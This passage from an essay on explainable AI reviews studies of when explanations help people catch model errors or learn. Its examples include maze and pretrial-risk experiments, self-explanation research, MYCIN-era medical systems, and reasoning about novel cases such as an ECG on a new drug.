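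The interactive explanations may have reinforced existing biases. After the pretrial task, participants named the three features that had most influenced them. Those who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name previous convictions, which are among the best predictors in those records. In the reoffending task they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues note that race is correlated with the outcome in those data, so naming it was not necessarily a misjudgement. People can also be wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson found. The evidence for reinforced bias is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the results of a pilot study with 15 people. One participant rejected a prediction because they considered drug offences minor. Another thought the model was wrong to treat violent offences as a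 sign that a defendant would comply. Both were using the explanations to check the model against their own intuitions, which catches errors only where those intuitions are better than the model.

The participants were online workers, and judges might do better. The models were also very simple by current standards. Still, Liu and colleagues directly varied how familiar the cases were, and neither kind of explanation let people reliably spot mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

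### How confident people feel in themselves

Chiang and Yin (2021) found in *You'd Better Stop!* that people relied more on a model when cases differed from its training data, because they thought they were worse at such cases themselves. The opposite happened with young defendants. In Liu's biography task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies, which weakly supports Chiang and Yin's result. Perhaps having less text made people less confident. If so, they were mistaken, since people without AI were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones.

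How much people rely on a model seems to depend partly on how sure they are of their own judgement, which may have little to do with whether the model is right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little information about a model's accuracy judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is a sensible test if their confident judgements are usually right, but it fails when the person and the model make the same mistake. The man on the new drug has a normal trace, so the cardiologist feels sure that his heart is healthy. When the model agrees and cites the same trace, it is making the same mistake she is.

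### When explanations do reduce overreliance

Explanations have helped people catch errors in experiments where the explanation made the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task.

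A small calculation shows how the trade-off works. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals an error and leads to the right answer, it is worth making when

pL > c.

An explanation can make people check more by reducing the effort of checking, but it doesn't reduce that effort if it takes as long to examine as the original problem.

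Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no observable difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following a line is far less work than searching, the path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace square by square, did no better than a suggestion with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong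 suggestion.

The researchers also varied the reward, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong, checking is worth about 10 cents on average at the higher reward and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Few people would search a large maze for a fifth of a cent, and it may be reasonable not to.

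This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but the conditions were favourable. Participants practised with feedback before the test, and the researchers put a visible flaw in every wrong explanation. A real system may give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible flaw.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the broader claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They listed 29 tasks from earlier studies and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. People working with an AI did better in all five tasks where the explanations let them verify the answer, including the mazes. Of the 24 tasks where the explanations did not allow this, they did better in only three, and in those three they also did better when they saw only the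 AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves and may have known the results when they did so.

They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain hard puzzles. Finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no connected points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. A quotation from a trusted document can make the answer to a factual question similarly easy to check. Feature attributions usually don't make a model's output easy to check. If a tool reports that the width of the main spike had the largest influence on the output, the cardiologist still has to work out whether the patient has heart disease.

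On this account, an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to help someone catch an error. If the highlighted path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right even if the AI found it by some other method. Faithfulness matters when a listener wants to know how the AI will behave on other cases, which checking one answer doesn't reveal. A failed check shows that the explanation is wrong, but not necessarily the answer. If the path crosses a wall, the suggested exit might still be reachable by another route.

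Designers can instead force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A hospital would have trouble keeping a system like that in use, especially where doctors are short of time. A commenter on Hullman's blog post, who had studied decision support in acute care, had never met a clinician who found SHAP values useful there. That is one person's experience, but it is to be expected if reading the values takes time and doesn't help clinicians check the answer.

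### Checking a novel case

People can check some new answers without having seen similar ones. A path through a new maze is easy to check because the rule against crossing walls is the same in every maze. Similarly, a reader can check a quotation from a document published this morning, and a mathematician can check a proof of a new theorem.

Medical judgements are often different, because confirming the stated reason may not test the conclusion. Suppose the model clears the man on the new drug and gives his normal trace as the reason. The cardiologist can confirm in seconds that the trace is normal, which would be a useful check for an ordinary patient. But this drug can hide a thickened heart wall, so the trace could look normal even if the model is wrong. She would need an ultrasound scan to test the conclusion, and the scan would answer the question without the model, so the explanation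 no longer saves her any work.

She may also not know that she needs a better check. People decide how closely to examine advice by how often they think it is wrong, which they judge from earlier cases. If the model has been wrong for one in a hundred ordinary patients but is wrong for half of those on the drug, a doctor who relies on its usual record will underestimate the risk fifty-fold. By the earlier calculation, an expensive scan might not be worth ordering at a 1 per cent risk of error but clearly would be at 50 per cent.

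Improving the model can make this worse. As a model makes fewer errors on ordinary cases, people have good reason to check its answers less often. If most of the remaining errors are in novel cases that look ordinary, fewer people will be checking when one arrives. An explanation could counter this by including evidence that the case is novel, such as the fact that the model had no training data on patients taking the drug. The cardiologist would then know when to order the scan, but not what it will find.

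### Can it be right to accept a wrong answer?

All these experiments count accepting wrong advice as a failure. Hullman objects that accepting it may have been the best decision available. Suppose a cardiologist is right about 80 per cent of a certain kind of patient and a model is right about 90 per cent, and nothing helps her tell which of the model's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to accept all the model's answers, because she will then be wrong about one patient in ten instead of one in five. But she will also accept every wrong answer, so a researcher would record her overreliance as 100 per cent.

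A commenter on the same post compared this to a bet at even odds that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. The bet wins two times in three, so taking it is sensible even if the die then lands on 5. Hullman wants a measure that does not penalise reasonable decisions and that separates different mistakes. For example, a doctor may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or she may judge it correctly and then choose badly. Training her to estimate the AI's accuracy would help only with the first mistake. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following it was a good policy.

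The objection applies more to some of the experiments than others. Whether a defendant will fail to appear in court depends partly on things that have not happened yet, so even the best possible forecast will often be wrong. When Liu's participants agreed with a wrong prediction, the record may have contained no sign of the error. But in the mazes, every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, so anyone who looked closely enough could have rejected it. A participant who stood to gain one cent might reasonably have decided not to look, though.

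Jabbour's experiment is harder to classify. The clinicians had no obvious reason to expect a biased model, but those who saw explanations could see some evidence of the bias. Whether they should have acted on it depends on how clearly the highlighted regions showed what the model was using. Either way, the biased predictions did harm, because clinicians diagnosed less accurately with them than without AI, even if many were reasonable to accept the advice.

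Hullman's objection also changes what we should expect of the cardiologist. If she does not know that the second man takes a new drug, she may be right to rely on a model that has worked well for her, even though it will misdiagnose him. If she does know, relying on the model is much harder to defend, because its 90 per cent success rate came from patients who were not taking the drug.

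## What do people learn from explanations?

A doctor may remember an explanation and judge later patients differently because of it, including patients the explainer never sees. MYCIN's designers relied on this when they named educating students as one purpose of explanation. An explanation can help in this way even if the explainer gets the next case wrong. For example, a cardiologist who is about to misjudge the man on the new drug may already have taught a student enough about hearts for the student to judge his case correctly.

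A listener might learn about the subject, such as how a thick heart wall alters an ECG. She might also learn the explainer's habits, which would let her predict its next answer. Or she might learn its limits, meaning the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong, which would help most directly with a novel case. There is fairly good evidence that explanations can teach the subject, but very little that they teach an explainer's limits.

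### Students who explain to themselves

Much of the research on learning concerns people who produce explanations, not people who receive them. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-Explanations*, had eight students study a physics textbook and think aloud as they read three worked examples. In one, a block hangs from strings that meet in a knot. The solution treats the knot as the body to analyse but doesn't give the reason, which is that all the strings pull on the knot and, since it stays still, the pulls must cancel out. A student who learns only the steps can copy them for another block on strings, but may not know what to do when the problem changes.

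The students then solved twelve problems that resembled the examples and seven from the end of the chapter, which they could not solve by copying. The researchers compared the four students who did best with the four who did worst.

| | Stronger students | Weaker students |
|---|---|---|
| Similar problems solved | 96% | 62% |
| End-of-chapter problems solved | 68% | 30% |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
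| Explanations that drew on Newton's laws, per example | 4.75 | 0.7 |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |

The stronger students mostly supplied reasons that the book had left out. One remarked that the forces had to cancel, because otherwise the body would not be at rest. About a third of the weaker students' explanations only described the diagram. Both groups had stated Newton's laws equally fully before they reached the examples, so the stronger students did not simply know the principles better from the start. But a comparison of eight students can't rule out that they were more able or more interested, and that this made them both explain more and solve more problems.

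For *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi and a different group of colleagues asked pupils to explain a text instead of waiting for them to do so unprompted. Fourteen pupils aged about 13 read 101 sentences on blood circulation and explained each one to themselves, while ten others read the passage twice. Some test questions went well beyond the text, such as why the pulmonary vein, which carries blood from the lungs to the heart, has no valve. The passage said that valves stop blood from flowing backwards, but the pupils had to work out that the lungs are close enough to the heart for its pumping to keep the blood moving.

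Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and 22 among those who reread. On the two hardest sets of questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. This is better evidence that explaining causes learning, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers had chosen rereading to make the study times roughly equal, but the pupils who explained averaged about two hours on the text and the others just over one. The researchers also asked the pupils who explained, at 22 places, what a part of the system was for, and many of the harder questions depended on working that out.

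Unlike these pupils, a doctor who reads an AI model's explanation did not produce it. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of pupils learning mathematics and computing in small groups. Pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them had few significant links with achievement. Abler pupils probably give more explanations, so this doesn't prove that giving them helps. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tested this directly by separating the act of explaining from the content of the explanation, and its preliminary results also favoured students who produced their own. Other experiments have found that ready-made explanations work just as well, and they presumably work better when a learner can't produce a correct one. Still, an explanation may teach its reader less than it taught its writer. When Hegdé and Bart gave novices an expert's verdicts, adding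 the expert's explanations did not help them further.

### Why explaining leads people to general patterns

Explaining something usually means showing that it is an instance of something more general. For example, if we say that Bob has a cold because he caught a germ, we treat his cold as one case of how germs spread. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, proposed that people who explain do better on new problems because looking for an explanation makes them look for a pattern, and patterns carry over to new cases.

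Researchers showed people pictures of eight alien robots of two types, "glorps" and "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies, and three of the four drents had round ones. Less obviously, all the glorps had pointed feet and all the drents had flat feet, though no two robots had feet of exactly the same shape. Across three experiments, people asked to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to find the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied as they liked. The rule would also have let them classify a robot whose feet had a shape they had never seen. People who described the robots learned more of their individual details.

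That loss of detail matters when a pattern has exceptions. For *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories. One category was mostly for cold climates and the other for warm ones, and each vehicle had its own colour. For half of the participants, the climate rule always worked. For the rest, it gave the wrong answer for two vehicles in every round of ten, so they could get everything right only by remembering the colours. After each guess, participants saw the vehicle's correct category, then either explained why it belonged there or said whatever they were thinking.

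When the rule had exceptions, 52 per cent of those who explained never had a perfect round in fifteen attempts, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. Those who explained learned the climate features better and the colours worse. The researchers got a similar result when 164 people learned which of ten imaginary individuals often gave to charity. When the patterns had exceptions, those who explained made more mistakes, especially on the exceptions themselves, and they were still making more mistakes in the fifth and last round.

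A medical student who explains a series of normal ECGs may thoroughly learn that a normal trace means a healthy heart. That rule will serve her well until she meets a patient on a new drug for whom it doesn't hold. Explaining can also pull people towards what they already believe. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues found that five-year-olds who explained their observations tended to favour the hypothesis that covered more of them and, in another study, the one that agreed with their prior knowledge. Both preferences are usually sensible, but a case may be novel because prior knowledge no longer applies to it.

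The vehicles are a harsh test in one respect, because their exceptions had no discoverable cause and looking for one was wasted effort. The man on the drug is an exception with a cause, and a student in the habit of asking why might find it. Williams and Lombrozo's robot experiments gave some indication that explaining an anomaly helps people revise their beliefs. But she would first have to know that he is an anomaly. The participants in these experiments always learned the right answer within seconds, whereas she would see a normal trace and no sign that anything was wrong.

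### A game strategy taught by machine

People might learn more from explanations that a machine has written to teach them. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, using a game that is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take turns to claim territories on three islands, and they win by holding either a whole island or all three instances of a resource. The game had to look different because most adults already play noughts and crosses too well to improve much.

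The explanations came from MIPlain, a program that learns strategies as logical rules. For example, its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves the player with two "pairs" and the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third space is empty, and the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. The researchers turned these rules into short texts and pictures, with some editing by hand.

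The main comparison involved 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test. They practised on nine positions and saw which of two moves was right in each. Half of them also saw MIPlain's explanations. Everyone then faced fifteen more positions, five each that a player could win in one, two or three moves. Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying with it − accuracy after studying without it.

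Seeing the explanations helped people with wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and had no clear effect on wins in one. For wins in three, the effect was negative (p = 0.005), and people who had seen the explanations got worse. The harmful explanations restated the program's own rules, so the harm can't be due to explanations that misrepresented the program.

Ai and colleagues give two conditions that an explanation must meet to help. It has to be short enough to learn, and following it has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. They measure the difficulty of learning a rule by the number of rules of the same length that a learner might have to search through. With the building blocks MIPlain used, each extra clause multiplies that number by 32, so a rule of n clauses is one of up to

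32ⁿ

possibilities. That is about a thousand for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. Judging by their written answers, the online workers could describe at most two clauses of the three-move strategy, which has seven. The researchers think these people learned part of the rule and were worse off with the part than with nothing. The one-move rule fails the other condition. It says, in effect, to make the winning move, and that saves no work. Only the two-move rule was both short enough and useful.

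The account is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Ai and colleagues took the two-clause limit from written answers that participants gave after the same game, so they still need to test it on new people and new problems. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and a small group of university students showed none either. The positions in the final test were also only mildly novel, since they were rotated or mirrored versions of those in the first. Still, the result is a warning for medicine, where a complete account of when an ECG can mislead would need far more than seven clauses. A doctor who remembers half of it might do worse than one who relies on experience. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a long strategy in small pieces, starting with the easiest.

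### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Grandmasters have much more knowledge to connect a new idea to. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach them ideas from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Because AlphaZero never studied human games, it may have found ideas that people have missed. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes a method for finding these concepts, each represented as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. The researchers then chose positions that illustrated each concept.

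Four grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried others, and all four improved. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice, but the study suggests that people at the top of a field can learn something new from an opaque system.

The players learned without an explanation in the usual sense. AlphaZero's moves came without reasons, so the players had to work out for themselves what the moves had in common, much as Chi's stronger students supplied the reasons missing from their textbook. Learning this way may suit experts better than beginners. The players also learned about chess, not about AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who has absorbed one of its ideas may play better without having any particular insight into which positions it misjudges.

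### What students keep after AI help

If learners benefit from doing the explaining, an AI model that does it for them could leave them worse off. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away the answer, and some with only their books and notes.

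During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam that everyone sat without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hints scored about the same as that group.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students had just learned, not what they remembered months later. The trial also compared whole tutoring systems, so its results can't be attributed to explanations alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, which should help, but if the problem is that students copy solutions instead of working them out, they may copy more from a more accurate model. A hospital that lets trainees read ECGs with an AI model's help faces the same problem,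 because good results with that help don't show that the trainees are learning to read ECGs.

### Learning how the explainer behaves

To predict what an adviser will say next, people need to learn about the adviser as well as the subject. The evidence that explanations help with this is weaker. Explanations barely helped Hong and Roth's volunteers predict GPT-4's answers. In *Evaluating XAI*, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) studied advice on insulin doses for people with diabetes. Rule-based explanations helped participants name the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but did not help them predict what the system would advise in another situation.

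Identifying the factor that decided a piece of advice is a different skill from predicting how the advice would change in another case. Someone may know that planned exercise decided the last piece of advice without knowing how much exercise would reverse it, or whether a high blood-sugar reading would override it. If participants were asked only whether they understood the system, they might well think they did because they could name the right factor.

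Van der Waa and colleagues also found that explanations seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Like the people in Liu's experiments, these participants had not learned the system's limits. This is not surprising, because an explanation of a correct answer describes reasoning that worked and seldom includes the conditions under which the same reasoning would fail. To learn those conditions, people need to see the explainer's mistakes as well as the correct answers, or know enough about the subject to recognise a mistake themselves.

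Learning the subject can therefore protect a listener indirectly. A student who understands how a thick heart wall produces its mark on an ECG has a reason to wonder whether a drug could remove that mark. Her protection is weaker if she learned everything from the explainer she is now checking. If an AI model with no data on the new drug teaches her to read ECGs well, she will catch many of its mistakes on ordinary patients. But when she agrees with it that the man on the drug has a healthy heart, her agreement is almost no further evidence that he does, because the model taught her to trust a normal trace.

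## When does an explanation give good reason for confidence in a new case?

A student who has only learned to trust a normal trace has a rule without the reason behind it. One of MYCIN's prescribing rules, not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, shows how much difference a reason can make. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that when he joined the project, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct.

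### Knowing when to break a rule

Tetracycline binds to calcium, so in a young child it collects in growing bones and teeth, and it can stain the permanent teeth for life. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Clancey argued that a doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule against giving the drug to young children. She may have to prescribe it despite the staining if the infection could kill the child, whereas the rule alone forbids it however serious the infection is.

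When MYCIN's builders asked doctors to justify their rules, the doctors very often couldn't. Clancey thought they managed without reasons because the steps between evidence and conclusion are generally the same from one patient to the next. A novel case is dangerous when one of those unstated steps has changed. For example, a thick heart wall makes taller spikes on an ECG because it contains more muscle, which tends to produce a stronger electrical signal. A doctor who knows these steps can ask whether a new drug alters any of them.

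Newer relatives of tetracycline, such as doxycycline, bind less calcium and work at lower doses, so the calcium-binding explanation implies that they should stain teeth less. Older reports found staining in 23 to 92 per cent of young children exposed to the original drugs. *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives* (Machuca-Portillo, Suárez-Marchena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six small studies of children under eight. In the three with a comparison group, staining was 0.7 percentage points more common in treated children (confidence interval −1.5 to 2.8). An earlier review, *Dental safety of short-term doxycycline use in children under 8 years*, found one case of staining among 162 children, in a premature baby less than two months old.

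The mechanism gave doctors good reason to doubt that the old rule applied to the new drugs, but someone had to examine children's teeth to find out how much staining to expect. The evidence is still weak, especially for tigecycline, another of the newer drugs. Tigecycline also binds less calcium, yet 2 of the 12 children in the only study of it had stained teeth, and the study had no comparison group.

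### Tracing steps and justifying them

An explanation can list every step of a decision without giving a reason for any of them. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program developed at MIT, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When a patient had too much calcium in the blood, its explanation was that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. This accurately described what the program did, but didn't show a doctor why calcium mattered. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compared the program to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing why the cake needs baking powder. A program can likewise work without containing the knowledge its programmer used to write it.

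Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program itself from medical facts and general principles, and recorded how it did so. One principle was to reduce the dose if the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous effect as too much of the drug. High calcium, low potassium and the drug digitalis all make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. XPLAIN therefore wrote a check for each of the two conditions and could give the shared effect as the reason. The same principle lets XPLAIN write a check for a condition that nobody has programmed yet, once someone adds the fact that the condition has this effect.

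The older program had also reduced the dose for elderly patients, on the grounds that age makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout came to think that age matters mainly because ageing kidneys remove the drug more slowly. Both reasons support a lower dose for most elderly patients, but only the first supports it for an old woman with excellent kidneys. A list of the program's steps would not have shown this difference.

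A reason for each factor doesn't settle what to do when two occur together. A patient with both high calcium and low potassium might need one dose reduction or two. For digitalis, the patient needs two, but that is a separate medical fact that neither reason includes.

### Explanations that reach beyond the data

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gives an account of why some explanations still hold when circumstances change. He argues that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. We can test an explanation by intervening, which means changing one thing in a way that could affect the outcome only through that thing. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger won't cause one, so the reading stops being a good sign once we interfere with the needle.

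The new drug is like the finger on the needle because it changes the trace without changing the heart wall. Someone who knows that the wall affects the trace, and not the other way round, can predict that the drug will make the trace misleading, but someone who knows only that the two go together cannot.

Woodward holds that a relationship can be explanatory even if it holds under only some interventions. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great. Such an explanation therefore supports confidence about new cases within the tested range, and less confidence outside it. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* sets a similar standard for medicine. Researchers should show that strengthening a mechanism and blocking it both change the outcome, that different ways of doing so give consistent results, and that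 the effect occurs at doses plausible in a living body.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that good explanations are "hard to vary", meaning that changing any detail would stop them from accounting for the facts. The Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess is grieving is easy to vary, since a different god with a different motive would explain winter just as well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is hard to vary, and it also has what Deutsch calls "reach". It implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter, which someone who had only ever seen Greek winters could work out without going there.

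Explanations can have reach, but one that is hard to vary can still fail in a new case. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to infer an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later applied the same laws to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and inferred another planet, which does not exist. Explaining those irregularities required a new theory of gravity. Newton's explanation was as hard to vary in the second case as in the first, so Le Verrier could not have used that quality to decide which prediction to trust. This fits Deutsch's view that all our explanations contain errors.

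### When the mechanism is wrong or incomplete

Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, so low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biologists had discredited this explanation but that it remained a useful way to remember the sign. A false explanation can thus lead doctors to the right answers about ordinary patients for years, but it becomes risky when someone reasons from it about an unusual patient.

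An explanation may leave out part of a mechanism that seems well understood. Drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack were expected to save lives, because those beats can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a trial that gave 1,827 heart attack patients one of three such drugs or a placebo. Ten months later, 4.5 per cent of the patients on two of the drugs had died of rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those on the placebo, because the drugs had set off another process that nobody suspected.

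According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, the philosopher Bennett Holman attributes the affair to massive bias from drug company sponsorship rather than to the reasoning, and denies that it shows statistics to be better evidence than mechanisms. He may be right about the cause, but a doctor who heard the explanation at the time could not have detected either the bias or the missing process from the explanation itself.

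The missing part may also lie outside the body. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu greatly reduced severe malnutrition among young children, while a similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Food presumably nourishes children in the same way in both places, but families in Bangladesh often used the extra food to replace what other members would have eaten. The programme there also taught mothers about nutrition, even though husbands did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household.

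The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a further difficulty, the "extrapolator's circle". To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new group, we have to study the new group, but if we learn enough about it, we no longer need the old one. Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where the groups are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes cancer far more readily in rats than in mice, because mice are much better at a late step that makes the poison harmless. Humans resemble rats at that step, so rats are the better guide to human risk.

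Howick and colleagues reply that the human evidence makes the rat studies redundant. They also object that this evidence came from blood samples and not from people who had developed cancer. The second objection weakens the first, because if blood samples can't show on their own that aflatoxin gives people cancer, the rat studies still contribute something. A hospital could apply Steel's method to the new heart drug by recording healthy volunteers' ECGs before and after they take it. That would test the doubtful step directly, without waiting for patients to be misdiagnosed.

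Howick and colleagues accept that knowing the mechanism sometimes helps. Aspirin benefits people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a scan can show which kind a patient has had. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors should have suspected trouble. In both examples, doctors can use the mechanism to identify people to whom a good result may not apply. This is easier than showing that a result does apply, because one altered step is enough to raise a doubt, whereas confidence requires every step to be intact and no other process to interfere.

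Clancey later became more cautious. In 1982 he treated the reason behind a rule as documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he thought people could produce any number of justifications for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would ask medical students to defeat MYCIN by finding new cases in the clinic and explaining why it failed on them.

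### Arguments that a listener can check

Patients usually can't judge a mechanism for themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Much of what they say will be "esoteric", meaning the novice can't check it. She may still learn from how the argument goes. If one expert never answers the other's objection, she has some reason to favour the one who raised it, even if she can't assess the objection.

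Suppose one cardiologist tells the man on the new drug that his ECG is normal and his heart is fine. A second says the drug can hide signs of a thick heart wall on an ECG, and the first only repeats that the ECG is normal. The man has good reason to ask for a scan, even though he knows nothing about ECGs and neither doctor has a track record with the drug.

Goldman recognised that this kind of evidence can mislead, because a quick, fluent answer may reflect practice in debating rather than knowledge. He suggested that the novice also consider four other things: whether other experts agree, what their credentials are, whether they have interests or biases, and how often each has been right before. Agreement adds little if the others would have followed the first expert whatever he said. For the same reason, a second AI model's critique of the first will not help much if both were trained on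 the same old records, since the drug is unlikely to appear in either model's output.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether she was right. But this check comes only after the event, and the man needs to know about his heart now. Any record he can consult comes from other patients.

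### Proof

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has examined. Adding up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, gives square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16). The proof that this always happens also covers sums too long for anyone to write out. If the proof is correct, it doesn't matter who wrote it or whether it is faithful to how they thought of it.

The difficulty is knowing whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an AI model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A formal proof reduces this dependence on experts because it is written in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had a model find new results and then write a Lean version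 of each argument. A reader who accepts the checker and its basic assumptions does not have to trust the model about the steps.

She still has to check what the model proved, because the guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. For instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's arithmetic for counting numbers, which has no negative numbers. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting a larger counting number from a smaller one always gives 0. A reader who took the minus sign in its everyday sense would think Lean had certified something false. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know what the statement was supposed to mean.

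An engineer faces a similar problem when she proves that a car's software will always brake in time. Her proof has to assume a top speed and a minimum grip on the road. If ice reduces the grip below that minimum, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the car. But the proof states its assumptions, so someone can check whether they hold in the current conditions. Nobody can write a similar proof for the cardiologist, because there is no exact statement of which traces come from healthy hearts.

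### Models simple enough to read

Rudin proposes replacing opaque models with models that people can read in full, rather than trying to explain the opaque ones. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida.

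These rules are the model itself, not a simplified account of it, so anyone can work out in advance what the model will predict for any defendant. A defendant can also check whether a clerical error in his record has changed his result, which would be very hard with a long secret formula.

The prediction can still be wrong. If a man of 19 is paralysed in an accident, the model will still predict an arrest. A judge who reads the rules can see that they take no account of the accident and may decide to ignore the prediction. That is an advantage over an opaque model, but it depends on what the judge knows. Liu's models were also simple, and showing people how each feature counted did not help them reliably spot mistakes about young defendants. Similarly, if a hospital gave its doctors a readable checklist for ECGs, they would know that any man with a normal trace passes, including the man on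 the new drug.

### Changed attributions as a warning

Comparing explanations across many cases might also help show when the cases have changed. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detector that computes a model's SHAP attributions for a set of familiar cases and a batch of new ones, then trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. If the second model does no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.5), the first model is treating the new cases much as it treated the old ones. The method doesn't need the correct answers for the new cases, which is useful because those answers often arrive late or never.

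In one test, Mougan and colleagues created two batches of 50,000 cases with two features each. Each feature had the same distribution in both batches, but the two features were unrelated in the first batch and slightly correlated in the second (0.2, where 1 is perfect). Tests on each feature separately found no significant difference between the batches (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60). The same tests on the attributions did find a difference, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

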